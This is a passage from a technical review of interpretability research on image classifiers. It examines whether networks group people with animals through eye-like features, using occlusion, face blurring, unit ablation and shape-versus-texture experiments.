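The sign is + for an activation that the mask lowered, − for one that it raised and 0 for one that it left alone. $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. If masking the left eye gives (+, +, 0, −) for one dog and (+, 0, 0, −) for another, the lists differ in one place out of four. Zeiler and Fergus report averages, and lower values mean that the mask has a more consistent effect:

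| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, masking an eye has a clearly more consistent effect than masking a random part of the dog. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes some correspondence between parts, although nobody labelled eyes for it. The difference almost disappears in layer 7, a fully connected layer near the output. They suggest this is because the upper layers have to distinguish between breeds.

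The eye's position in the image could explain some of this result, however. Layer 5 of the network ends in a grid of 6 by 6 positions, and in frontal photographs the left eye is often in roughly the same place. Masking it would then change the same cells of the grid in each picture, even if no unit responded to eyes in particular. The random masks probably affected different cells in each picture. Layer 7 has no grid, so an advantage due to position would also disappear there. A fairer control would mask the same arbitrary position in all five pictures.

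The experiment includes only dogs, but the measure would work equally well for pairs of one dog and one person. If position were controlled, a low value for such pairs would show that covering a human eye and covering a dog's eye affect the layer similarly.

### Which ImageNet classes need faces

Accuracy fell slightly overall in the face-blurring experiment (section 1), but it fell more in classes where the blur covered more of the image. Yang and colleagues found faces in 97.5% of the pictures of bridegrooms and 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a tropical fish. In 106 of the 1,000 classes, more than half of the pictures have a face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.30 percentage points in classes where the blur covered less than 1% of the image on average, compared with 4.04 points in classes where it covered at least 8%.

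In the classes with the largest losses, the blur obscures the object as well as the face behind it. Faces cover 29% of the area of the average harmonica and 31% of the average snorkel, a class that lost 6 points. These losses are therefore weak evidence that the network recognised a harmonica by the player's eyes.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on images with plain grey rectangles over the faces. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, more than the 0.4 points for blurring, presumably because a blurred face still has some usable colour and shape.

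They then took a ResNet-50 trained on each version of ImageNet and trained it further to find objects in ordinary photographs. Its score for finding people was 84.4 with the original ImageNet images, 84.8 with faces blurred and 84.5 with faces covered by grey rectangles. A network apparently doesn't need clear human faces in ImageNet to learn to detect people later, though the further training did include visible faces.

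Hiding faces has a larger effect when the task is to tell people apart. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) tested four networks trained to identify individuals by their bodies. All four became less accurate when the images no longer showed faces, especially on the harder of two datasets. They could also match cropped faces to some extent. How much a network relies on faces therefore depends partly on what its labels require it to distinguish, which for ImageNet is often animals and rarely people.

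### Removing heads and other parts from animals

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, compared eyes with feet in 3,558 ImageNet pictures from 76 classes of animal. Instead of sliding a square over each picture, they searched for the smallest area whose removal would make GoogLeNet lose confidence in the class. In its basic form, the search looks for the mask

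$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 removes it, which in this experiment meant blurring it. $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the masked picture and $f_c$ is the probability of the correct class. The first term penalises large deletions, so the search has to find the parts that matter most.

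In all 76 classes, the masks removed the area around the eyes more strongly than the area around the feet, but the difference varied widely. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers but only 1.07 times for bison, so the masks removed a bison's eyes and feet almost equally.

This is the broadest evidence that the region around the eyes matters for recognising animals, but it can't separate the eyes from the rest of the face. The masks had only 28 by 28 cells, each covering about 8 by 8 pixels, and Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further. If an animal's eyes and snout are close together, a mask that targets one will also blur the other. Feet are also an easier comparison than ears, horns or coat pattern would have been.

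More recent work on birds uses hand-marked body parts and better controls. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied networks that first score named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then use those scores to choose among 200 species. One of their networks calculates each attribute score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. For each attribute, they blurred the body part it describes. The predicted species changed in 49.4% of cases when the blurred part was the head and in 13.9% when it was another part.

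They also blurred random areas and unrelated parts to check that blurring alone did not explain the drop in scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the part an attribute describes lowered that attribute's score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The difference from blurring an unrelated part was smaller, at 0.153. One reason is that the network often used the head to score attributes of the body, wings and tail.

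Saralajew and colleagues trace this tendency to the training labels, which gave every picture of a species the same list of attributes. The network could therefore predict the whole list from any feature that identified the species, and heads identify bird species well. The score for a head attribute peaked near the head 80% of the time, while the score for a body attribute peaked near the body 18% of the time. When they trained the network on attributes recorded separately for each picture, the figure fell to 59% for head attributes and rose to 46% for body attributes.

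Networks trained on ImageNet also learn to recognise species and breeds, so they may rely on heads for the same reason. But this reliance does not necessarily make them represent animals and people more similarly. The shape of a beak or the colour of a crown is useful because it distinguishes one bird from another. A network could rely heavily on heads while using mostly features that no human head has.

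Training can also change how much accuracy a network loses when one part of the object is hidden. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) ranked the labeled parts of each bird by their importance to the network and masked the most important one. Accuracy fell by 12.36 percentage points in a network that learns new classes in stages, and by 9.11 points when the researchers added a training method meant to make the network rely on more features. The most important part could differ from picture to picture, so these figures are not specific to heads.

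### What a cover adds and what it leaves behind

A network processes a black or grey square like any other part of the picture, including the square's edges and corners. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly classified them as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. So if a researcher covers a dog's face and the network stops classifying the picture as "dog", the cause may be the cover rather than the missing eyes. The minimum control is a cover of the same size elsewhere in the picture, like the random blurs in the bird study.

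Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network on pictures with half of the patches missing, so that black squares were no longer unusual. But as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the retrained network may have learned to use other features, and so depend on eyes less than the original did.

Blurring part of an image looks gentler than filling it with grey, but it removes less information. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 pictures with the entire bird blurred or replaced with grey. The network still classified 26.4% of the pictures correctly when the bird was blurred and 13.3% when it was grey. A blurred bird keeps its colours and rough outline, and a grey one keeps its silhouette. Similarly, blurring a dog's face leaves a head-shaped patch of fur with darker areas where the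 eyes were, which may be enough to activate a crude eye-like feature.

The study's third option was inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible background. The network then classified 8.9% of the pictures correctly. This is far above chance with 1,000 possible answers, so the surroundings alone were sometimes enough to identify the bird.

Inpainting also works well for removing whole animals in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025). After the researchers replaced seals with realistic ice, a seal detector found nothing in 36 of 44 images. But when they used boats instead of ice, it still detected a seal in 10 of 20 cases, possibly because the boats shared contours or textures with seals. Eyes are harder to remove because there is no natural background to replace them with, and a dog's face with smooth fur over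 the eye sockets looks strange even if the fur is realistic.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested fill-ins including noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. None both removed information well and kept the image similar to those the network was trained on, and inpainting did not solve the problem either. Most fill-ins were not neutral, since a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to a class even when they filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose synthesising a fill-in for each network so that the activations just before the output are zero. This improves the trade-off, but an image that is neutral near the output could still activate eye-like units in the middle layers, where networks often process synthetic images differently from photographs (section 3).

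### Measuring the grouping again

Even if a cover hides a face perfectly, a change in class score alone does not show that the network groups categories differently. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on images with blurred faces, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 for "Siberian husky", although most pictures of either breed contain no human face. The two breeds look almost the same, and the networks had switched their preference between them. Top-5 accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for both. The large drop for one breed could therefore have occurred without any change in how the networks grouped dogs.

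To test the grouping, the researcher has to compare the altered pictures with one another, and the choice of which pictures to alter affects the result. In the toy network from section 2, suppose that covering the eyes lowers the eye-like channel to 0.1, and that the cover itself may excite a fourth channel, for square edges, at 0.5. The cosine similarities are then:

| Pictures altered | Person and dog | Person and car |
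|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Dog, invisible cover | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Person and dog, invisible cover | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Person and dog, visible square | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Person, dog and car, visible square | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Covering only the dog's eyes exaggerates the effect, because the person still has eyes and the dog does not. When an ideal, invisible cover hides the eyes of both, the person is about as similar to the car as to the dog. But with a visible square, the grouping seems to survive because the person and the dog share the square. Placing a square on the car as well corrects most of this error. A real experiment therefore needs covers on all categories, including those without eyes.

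Jain and colleagues scored how close a network's prediction for the altered image was to its original one in the WordNet hierarchy, which is a step towards measuring groups. By the time they had blacked out a quarter of the picture, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones. They also tested a vision transformer, which can leave out patches instead of painting over them. Its predictions remained related to the originals even when they removed the most important patches first. No small set of parts seems essential for that transformer to stay in roughly the right group, though the result covers all of ImageNet and not animals in particular.

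Bonner and Epstein's study of scenes used a more direct design. They masked everything in 50 pictures of rooms except a thin horizontal band, ran the pictures through the network and built a new dissimilarity matrix for each position of the band. The matrix for the unmasked pictures matched a scene-processing region of the brain, and they measured how much of that match each new matrix could account for. A band near the bottom accounted for about 70%. Researchers could apply the same procedure to pictures of people, animals and vehicles, keeping or removing the eyes instead of a band, and compare each new matrix with the original to see whether people and animals had become less similar to each other.

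## Removing units from the network

Unit ablation silences chosen units and leaves the picture unchanged. A researcher can silence a network's supposed eye detectors and check which classes it can no longer recognise. Covering an animal's eyes with a grey square adds stray edges to the picture and affects every unit whose receptive field includes the covered area, whether or not the unit responds to eyes.

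### How an ablation experiment works

The researcher chooses one or more units, usually whole channels, and sets their output to zero for every image. The rest of the network stays unchanged, because retraining it would let other units replace the missing ones. The researcher then runs labelled test images through the altered network and compares its accuracy on each class with the intact network's.

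*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) explains that fixing a unit's output at any constant, not only zero, removes its influence, because the output no longer depends on the image. The paper compares zero with the unit's average activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Setting units to their average did much more damage than setting them to zero, which is surprising because the average seems more neutral. A likely reason is that many units are at zero for most images, so a constant positive value adds a little false evidence to every image.

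Almost any damage lowers accuracy somewhat, so the researcher needs to know whether the target category suffers more than others. The specific effect is the drop for the target category minus the drop for control categories:

$$\text{specific effect} = (A_T - A'_T) - (A_C - A'_C)$$

Here $A_T$ and $A_C$ are the intact network's accuracy on the target and the controls, and $A'_T$ and $A'_C$ are the corresponding accuracies after ablation. If removing ten eye-like units lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on dogs (the target) and from 75% to 70% on vehicles (the controls), the specific effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

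The researcher then repeats the experiment with many random sets of ten units from the same layer. If the specific effects of these sets range from −2 to 3 points, the 15-point effect is due to which units were removed rather than how many.

### Small averages and large losses

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the most important. They scored each unit with

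$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0. They then removed units one at a time and measured the damage to overall performance.

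Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading.

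Removing a unit can severely reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and looked at each class separately. One AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom".

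Each class contributes 1/365 of the average accuracy, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, losing all ability to recognise beagles would lower a network's average accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

Removing a single unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units in the bed unit's layer. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that selective units matter little for average accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the larger the loss its removal tended to cause in the class it affected most, so the two sets of results are compatible.

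Looking for the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because a few classes will do badly by chance. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and looked for the worst-affected class in the same way. The losses were smaller than for real units, so chance can't account for all of the damage.

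Morcos and colleagues found that unselective units matter at least as much as selective ones. This is not evidence that eye-like units are unimportant, because even a perfect eye detector would count as fairly unselective. If its activation were 1 for all 398 animal classes in ImageNet and 0 for the rest, its selectivity would be only 0.43, because it responds to so many classes. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

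In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) report that removing some selective units improves performance. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, one at a time, and measured the change in the loss on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In AlexNet, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.43 in the first of these layers and −0.09 in the second.

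The improvements were tiny. Deleting one highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting an unselective one raised it by 0.293%. The typical deletion slightly harmed performance. Kanda and colleagues also examined 597 selective units in AlexNet whose deletion improved the overall loss. Deleting one of these units usually worsened performance on its own category and improved it on the others. When they deleted many units at once, networks with a mix of selective and unselective units did best. Their results therefore agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, despite the paper's title. The tests used only the five images in each class that the networks handled best, so they provide little evidence about difficult images, for which a specialised unit might matter more.

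Selective units can also be tested by discouraging them during training. Meta AI (2020) describes experiments that added a term for class selectivity to the loss function. Making units less selective left performance about the same or sometimes improved it, while making them more selective reduced it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't show whether a network needs selective units, because it only tests whether a network that already has them uses them. For category grouping, however, the relevant question is whether the network uses them. An ordinary network may group people with animals because of eye-like units even if another network could learn the same labels without them.

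### Removing several units at once

Removing several of a class's most important units lowers accuracy on that class far more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all scene classes, accuracy on the class fell by 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

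*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a similar experiment on the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same scenes. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50%. Removing the four units lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The results for the 20 most important units were:

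| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | Naming all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same was true of the other classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on different images, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images. They also found that units important to many classes match recognisable concepts better than units important to one class or none. An eye detector that helps the network recognise hundreds of animals would be important to many classes.

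These experiments chose units by how much their removal hurt performance. Testing the role of eyes would require choosing units by what they respond to, which often produces smaller effects. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu looked for connected groups of units that respond to related concepts. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they found 27 units for clothing such as shirts, sweaters and trousers. Removing them lowered top-5 accuracy by 8 points for "clothing store", 6 for "gift shop" and 5 for "dressing room". Clothing is likely to appear in these scenes, but the losses are modest compared with the 40 points lost by removing ten units in the earlier experiments, although top-5 accuracy is a more forgiving measure.

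*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) predicts small effects of this kind. It notes that a ResNet can have up to 37 units that match the concept "airplane", and argues that removing all of them would probably only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect aeroplanes. The clothing result fits this prediction better than the ski resort result does. Removing eye-like units could have either a small or a large effect.

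A unit's importance also depends on how active it is. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer into 16 groups of equal size by their selectivity for a class and their average activation. In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing the group that was highest on both did the most damage. For the class "bookcase", removing this group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places on average in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

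Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each group. Some of the best probes used units that respond more to other classes than to the target class, because low activation is also informative. Yet removing those units did not affect how well the network recognised the class. This supports the warning in section 1 that a successful probe does not show what the network uses. The result is also a reason to match the random control sets to the eye-like units in average activation as well as size. If eye-like units are unusually active, removing them will probably do more damage than removing less active units, even if eyes are unimportant.

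### Removing face units

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged, or lesioned. Several have applied the same reasoning to face units in networks.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design required it. Dobs and colleagues used lesions to study this separation. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps of face recognition use general visual machinery, and only the final stages depend on components dedicated to faces.

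If ImageNet networks work in the same way, any features that human faces share with animals should be in the earlier stages. But the networks that developed separate units for faces had been trained on face recognition as a distinct task, which encouraged that separation. ImageNet training encourages it much less.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, came closer to the human-animal case. They used a self-supervised AlexNet, meaning one trained without labels, in this case on ImageNet's photographs. The network received differently altered versions of the same photograph and learned to produce similar outputs for them, while keeping its output dimensions as independent of one another as possible.

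To find face-selective units, Prince and colleagues showed the network grey pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words, and objects (cars and guitars). They used a statistical test to find the units in each layer that responded more strongly to faces, and did the same for bodies, scenes and words. They also trained a linear classifier on the network's last hidden layer to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it reached a top-5 accuracy of 61.5%. They then set all the units of one type to zero throughout the network, left everything else unchanged, and measured accuracy on each class again.

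| Units removed | Classes with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds, and objects pictured with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle" |
| Body-selective | Animals and clothing |
| Scene-selective | Some places and large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, and objects such as "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" |

Removing face-selective units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes it affected most. Removing scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the losses on another. When they removed random sets with the same number of units in each layer, the losses varied little from class to class.

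Removing the face-selective units gives the best causal evidence that human and animal faces share units. The researchers chose these units without using animal pictures or ImageNet labels, yet some of the largest drops in accuracy were for dogs. A unit that responds equally to human and dog faces could still count as face-selective, because the comparison pictures did not include dogs. Classes that activated these units more strongly in the intact network also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.61).

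The losses have other possible explanations, though. The results for seat belts and cradles show that removing units can affect a class because people appear in its photographs, and dogs are often photographed with their owners. Repeating the measurement on pictures of dogs without people would show whether this explains the losses for dogs. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of eyes from that of other features faces share, such as a rounded outline with hair or fur around it. And since removing body-selective units also hurt the animal classes, people and animals may share features of the body as well as the face.

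Accuracy on dog breeds can fall without dogs becoming any less similar to people, as the switch between Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies showed (section 5). Around 120 breeds can fill the top five places, so confusion between them could account for much of the loss.

*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) compares face-selective units in self-supervised networks with a face-selective region of the human brain. The units reproduced most of the region's known preferences in tests of animacy, curvature and face shape. A preference for curvature would explain a response to both people and dogs more simply than an eye detector would. Removing the units would not distinguish the two explanations unless the researcher had first tested the units with curved objects that have no eyes.

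### Features spread over many units

Deleting a single unit may have little effect because each category involves most of a layer. Malakhova (2021), in *Representation of categories through prototypes formed based on coordinated activity of units*, found that as many as 93% of units take part in representing most categories, which would be 476 units in a layer of 512. She therefore describes a category by a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the activity of each pair of units rises and falls together across the category's images.

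A unit can respond to a picture without being necessary for classifying it. In the ski resort experiment, 20 of 512 units were enough for 77.7% accuracy, though hundreds of others may also have responded to the pictures. Most units probably add a little information that the network can do without.

Some units also duplicate one another. Suppose three eye-like units have activations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for a picture of a dog, and a later unit passes on only the largest value. Removing the first lowers the result from 0.8 to 0.7, and removing either of the others changes nothing. Removing all three lowers it to zero. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that eyes hardly matter, just as covering one eye at a time can make both look unimportant (section 5).

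*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this redundancy in practice, with several units representing the same feature. The network could recover to within four percentage points of its original performance after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. This recovery shows that the network can work without the lost filters, but the intact network may still have relied on them.

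How widely a network spreads its information depends on how it was trained. Dropout, which silences random units at each training step, discourages a network from depending on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing a single unit from that layer caused much smaller drops in accuracy for the worst-affected classes. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had a similar but weaker effect. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks with batch normalisation lose less accuracy when many units are removed. ResNets and many later designs use batch normalisation, so results from the original AlexNet probably overstate how much a single unit that responds to eye-like features would matter in a newer network.

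Two methods look for groups of units instead of single ones. The first, *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi), links units to a hierarchy of concepts from WordNet, in which "person", "animal" and "plant" are separate branches of "whole". For each concept, the method finds the areas of a layer's feature maps that matter most for it and trains a linear classifier to separate them from the areas for other concepts and from the background. To estimate how much each unit contributes to the classifier, it adds the unit to many random sets of other units and averages the change in the classifier's output. This average is the unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Unlike a single deletion, it gives credit to a unit that is useful only in combination with others.

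In the last convolutional stage of VGG-19, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". The network therefore has a unit for animals in general, although its labels name only narrow classes. Unit 199 contributed to "mammal", "bird" and "car". When Wang and colleagues applied their bird classifier to a picture of a car, it responded to the wheels. A search for shared eye features could also pick up wheels, since a wheel, like an eye, is a disc with a contrasting centre.

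Wang and colleagues do not single out a unit that "person" and "animal" share. Their hierarchy is also poorly suited to finding one, because they built it from ImageNet's classes, and its "person" presumably covers only three of them (section 1), including scuba divers, whose masks cover their eyes. Their method scrambles units in a separate classifier to measure the information they carry, rather than removing them from the network. Wang and colleagues checked the scores by using the selected units to locate objects in pictures. This worked well, but a network may not use the information that a classifier can find, as Hayne and colleagues showed.

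The second method, *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), does remove units from the network. It starts from the output unit for one class and works backwards. For each unit, it collects the 50 image patches that most activate that unit, then looks for a small set of units in the previous layer whose removal would change that collection most. Testing every possible set would take too long, so *NeurFlow* estimates each unit's influence from gradients and keeps the top few, usually 16. It then groups the selected units by the kinds of patches that activate them.

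Cao and colleagues tested the selected units on 50 ImageNet classes in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Silencing them always lowered accuracy more than silencing the same number of random units. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, silencing the selected units reduced accuracy almost to zero, while silencing random units made very little difference.

Cao and colleagues' most useful example concerns pictures that ResNet50 wrongly classified as "bee". One late layer had groups of units for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds. Silencing the petal or background group changed the wrong answers to something other than "bee", while silencing random units had a negligible effect. To check what each group responded to, they looked for the pictures whose "bee" score fell most when they silenced that group. These pictures contained petals or greenery. A suspected eye group could be checked the same way. If the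 pictures with the largest drops showed wheels and buttons as well as eyes, the group would need a different name.

NeurFlow analyses one class at a time, so it does not search for features that categories share. But a researcher could run it on "beagle" and on a class with visible people, such as "baseball player", and check whether any group of units appears in both results.

### The experiment that is missing

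There seems to be no published study that removes eye-like or face-like units and then measures how similar people and animals still are. Prince and colleagues had nearly everything required, but they measured accuracy. A decisive version would compare pictures of people, animals and vehicles, with no people in the animal pictures and similar backgrounds throughout. The strength of the grouping could be

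$$G = \bar{s}(\text{person}, \text{animal}) - \bar{s}(\text{person}, \text{vehicle})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures from the two categories. The effect of the eye-like units is then

$$E = \bar{G}_{\text{random}} - G_{\text{eye}}$$

where $G_{\text{eye}}$ is the grouping without the eye-like units and $\bar{G}_{\text{random}}$ is its average after removing matched random sets. If *G* is 0.40 in the intact network, 0.37 without random units and 0.15 without the eye-like ones, *E* is 0.22, more than half of the original grouping.

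The researcher should choose the units with one set of pictures and measure the grouping with another. Pictures of eyes alone, faces with the eyes covered, and eyeless discs such as wheels and buttons would help distinguish units that respond to eye-like features from those that respond to whole faces or circles. Because eye-like features may be spread over many units, it would be best to remove progressively more units, and also to remove directions in activation space.

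The layer where the researcher measures similarity also matters. In the layer that contains the removed units, removing features that people and animals share will usually lower their similarity simply because of how it is calculated. A drop in later layers is more informative, because the remaining units could have preserved the grouping but did not.

The choice between zero and the average matters here too. In the toy network from section 2, setting the eye-like channel to zero makes the person equally similar to the dog and the car (0.71), while setting it to its average of 0.6 leaves the person more similar to the dog than to the car (0.76 against 0.67). Euclidean distances in that layer are the same with either value because a constant shared by all pictures cancels out. A result would be much more convincing if it held for both replacement values and both measures.

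A large *E* would mean that the grouping depends on the removed units. To attribute the effect to eyes, the researcher would also have to remove equally active units for other shared features, such as limbs or fur, and find a smaller effect. An *E* near zero would be harder to interpret, because some eye-like features might have survived the ablation. The researcher could check by training a new probe to detect eyes in the damaged network. If the probe failed and the network still represented people as close to animals, other features must be enough to produce the grouping.

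## Shape, texture and the arrangement of parts

An eye-like unit responds to a shape, namely a dark disc in a lighter surround. This is compatible with the best-known claim about networks trained on ImageNet, that they recognise objects mainly by texture, because "shape" covers several cues that a network could use independently.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. A texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of fur. By these definitions, a picture filled with hundreds of eyes would be a texture, but the rim of an animal's eye is part of its shape. The outline of the whole animal is also part of its shape, although a network may treat the two very differently.

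It is therefore more useful to distinguish four cues. If the grouping of people with animals depended on only one of them, three common ways of altering pictures should affect it as follows:

| Cue | Example | Pieces of the picture shuffled | Silhouette only | Fine detail blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a local part | The disc of an eye | Survives if the pieces are larger than the part | Disappears, since eyes lie inside the outline | Survives if the part is large |
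| Arrangement of parts | Two eyes above a nose or snout | Disappears | Mostly disappears | Survives |
| Overall outline | A head on a body with limbs | Disappears | Survives | Survives |
| Surface texture | Fur or skin | Survives | Disappears | Disappears |

Texture and outline alone are unlikely to explain why networks group people with animals. Photographs of people mostly show skin and clothes rather than fur, and a standing person has a different outline from a dog. A dog seen from the side may even have an outline more like a car's than a person's, as the pose units in section 2 suggest. Both cues could still help explain why networks group animals with one another.

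### Early evidence for shape

Networks can name many objects from their silhouettes, which contain no texture. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested CaffeNet (a close relative of AlexNet), VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on 61 drawings of common objects. The networks named 80% to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when the drawings were grey and by another 30 when they were solid black silhouettes. People also found silhouettes harder, but did better than the networks.

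In a second experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes that combined three overall forms (tall, square or wide) with three kinds of contour (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People judge the similarity of these shapes by their contours, and the networks' output layers likewise tended to represent two spiky shapes more similarly than two tall ones. Kubilius and colleagues take this as evidence of a human-like sensitivity to shape. But spikes and curves are local features, so a network insensitive to overall form would give much the same result.

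Their last experiment used 54 photographs from six categories, chosen so that each object had counterparts of similar shape in the other categories. GoogLeNet's output layer separated natural objects from man-made ones almost perfectly, even though fewer than half of the 54 objects were among its training classes. The networks' activations also matched people's category judgements about as well for silhouettes as for the original photographs. Silhouettes show no eyes, so networks must be able to pick up some category structure from contours alone. However, the activations matched people's shape judgements much more closely than their category judgements.

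### Pictures with conflicting shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories to challenge the view that networks recognise objects by shape. They made the pictures with style transfer, which combines the contours of one image with the texture statistics of another. A ResNet-50 shown the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

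The full set had 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks in the experiment had classified every one of these source photographs correctly. The measure of shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored far lower, with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

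The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a network whose answers match the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that when all 1,000 labels were allowed, convolutional networks' answers matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so the formula discards three quarters of the answers. With a restricted list of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and pictures, these averages imply a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

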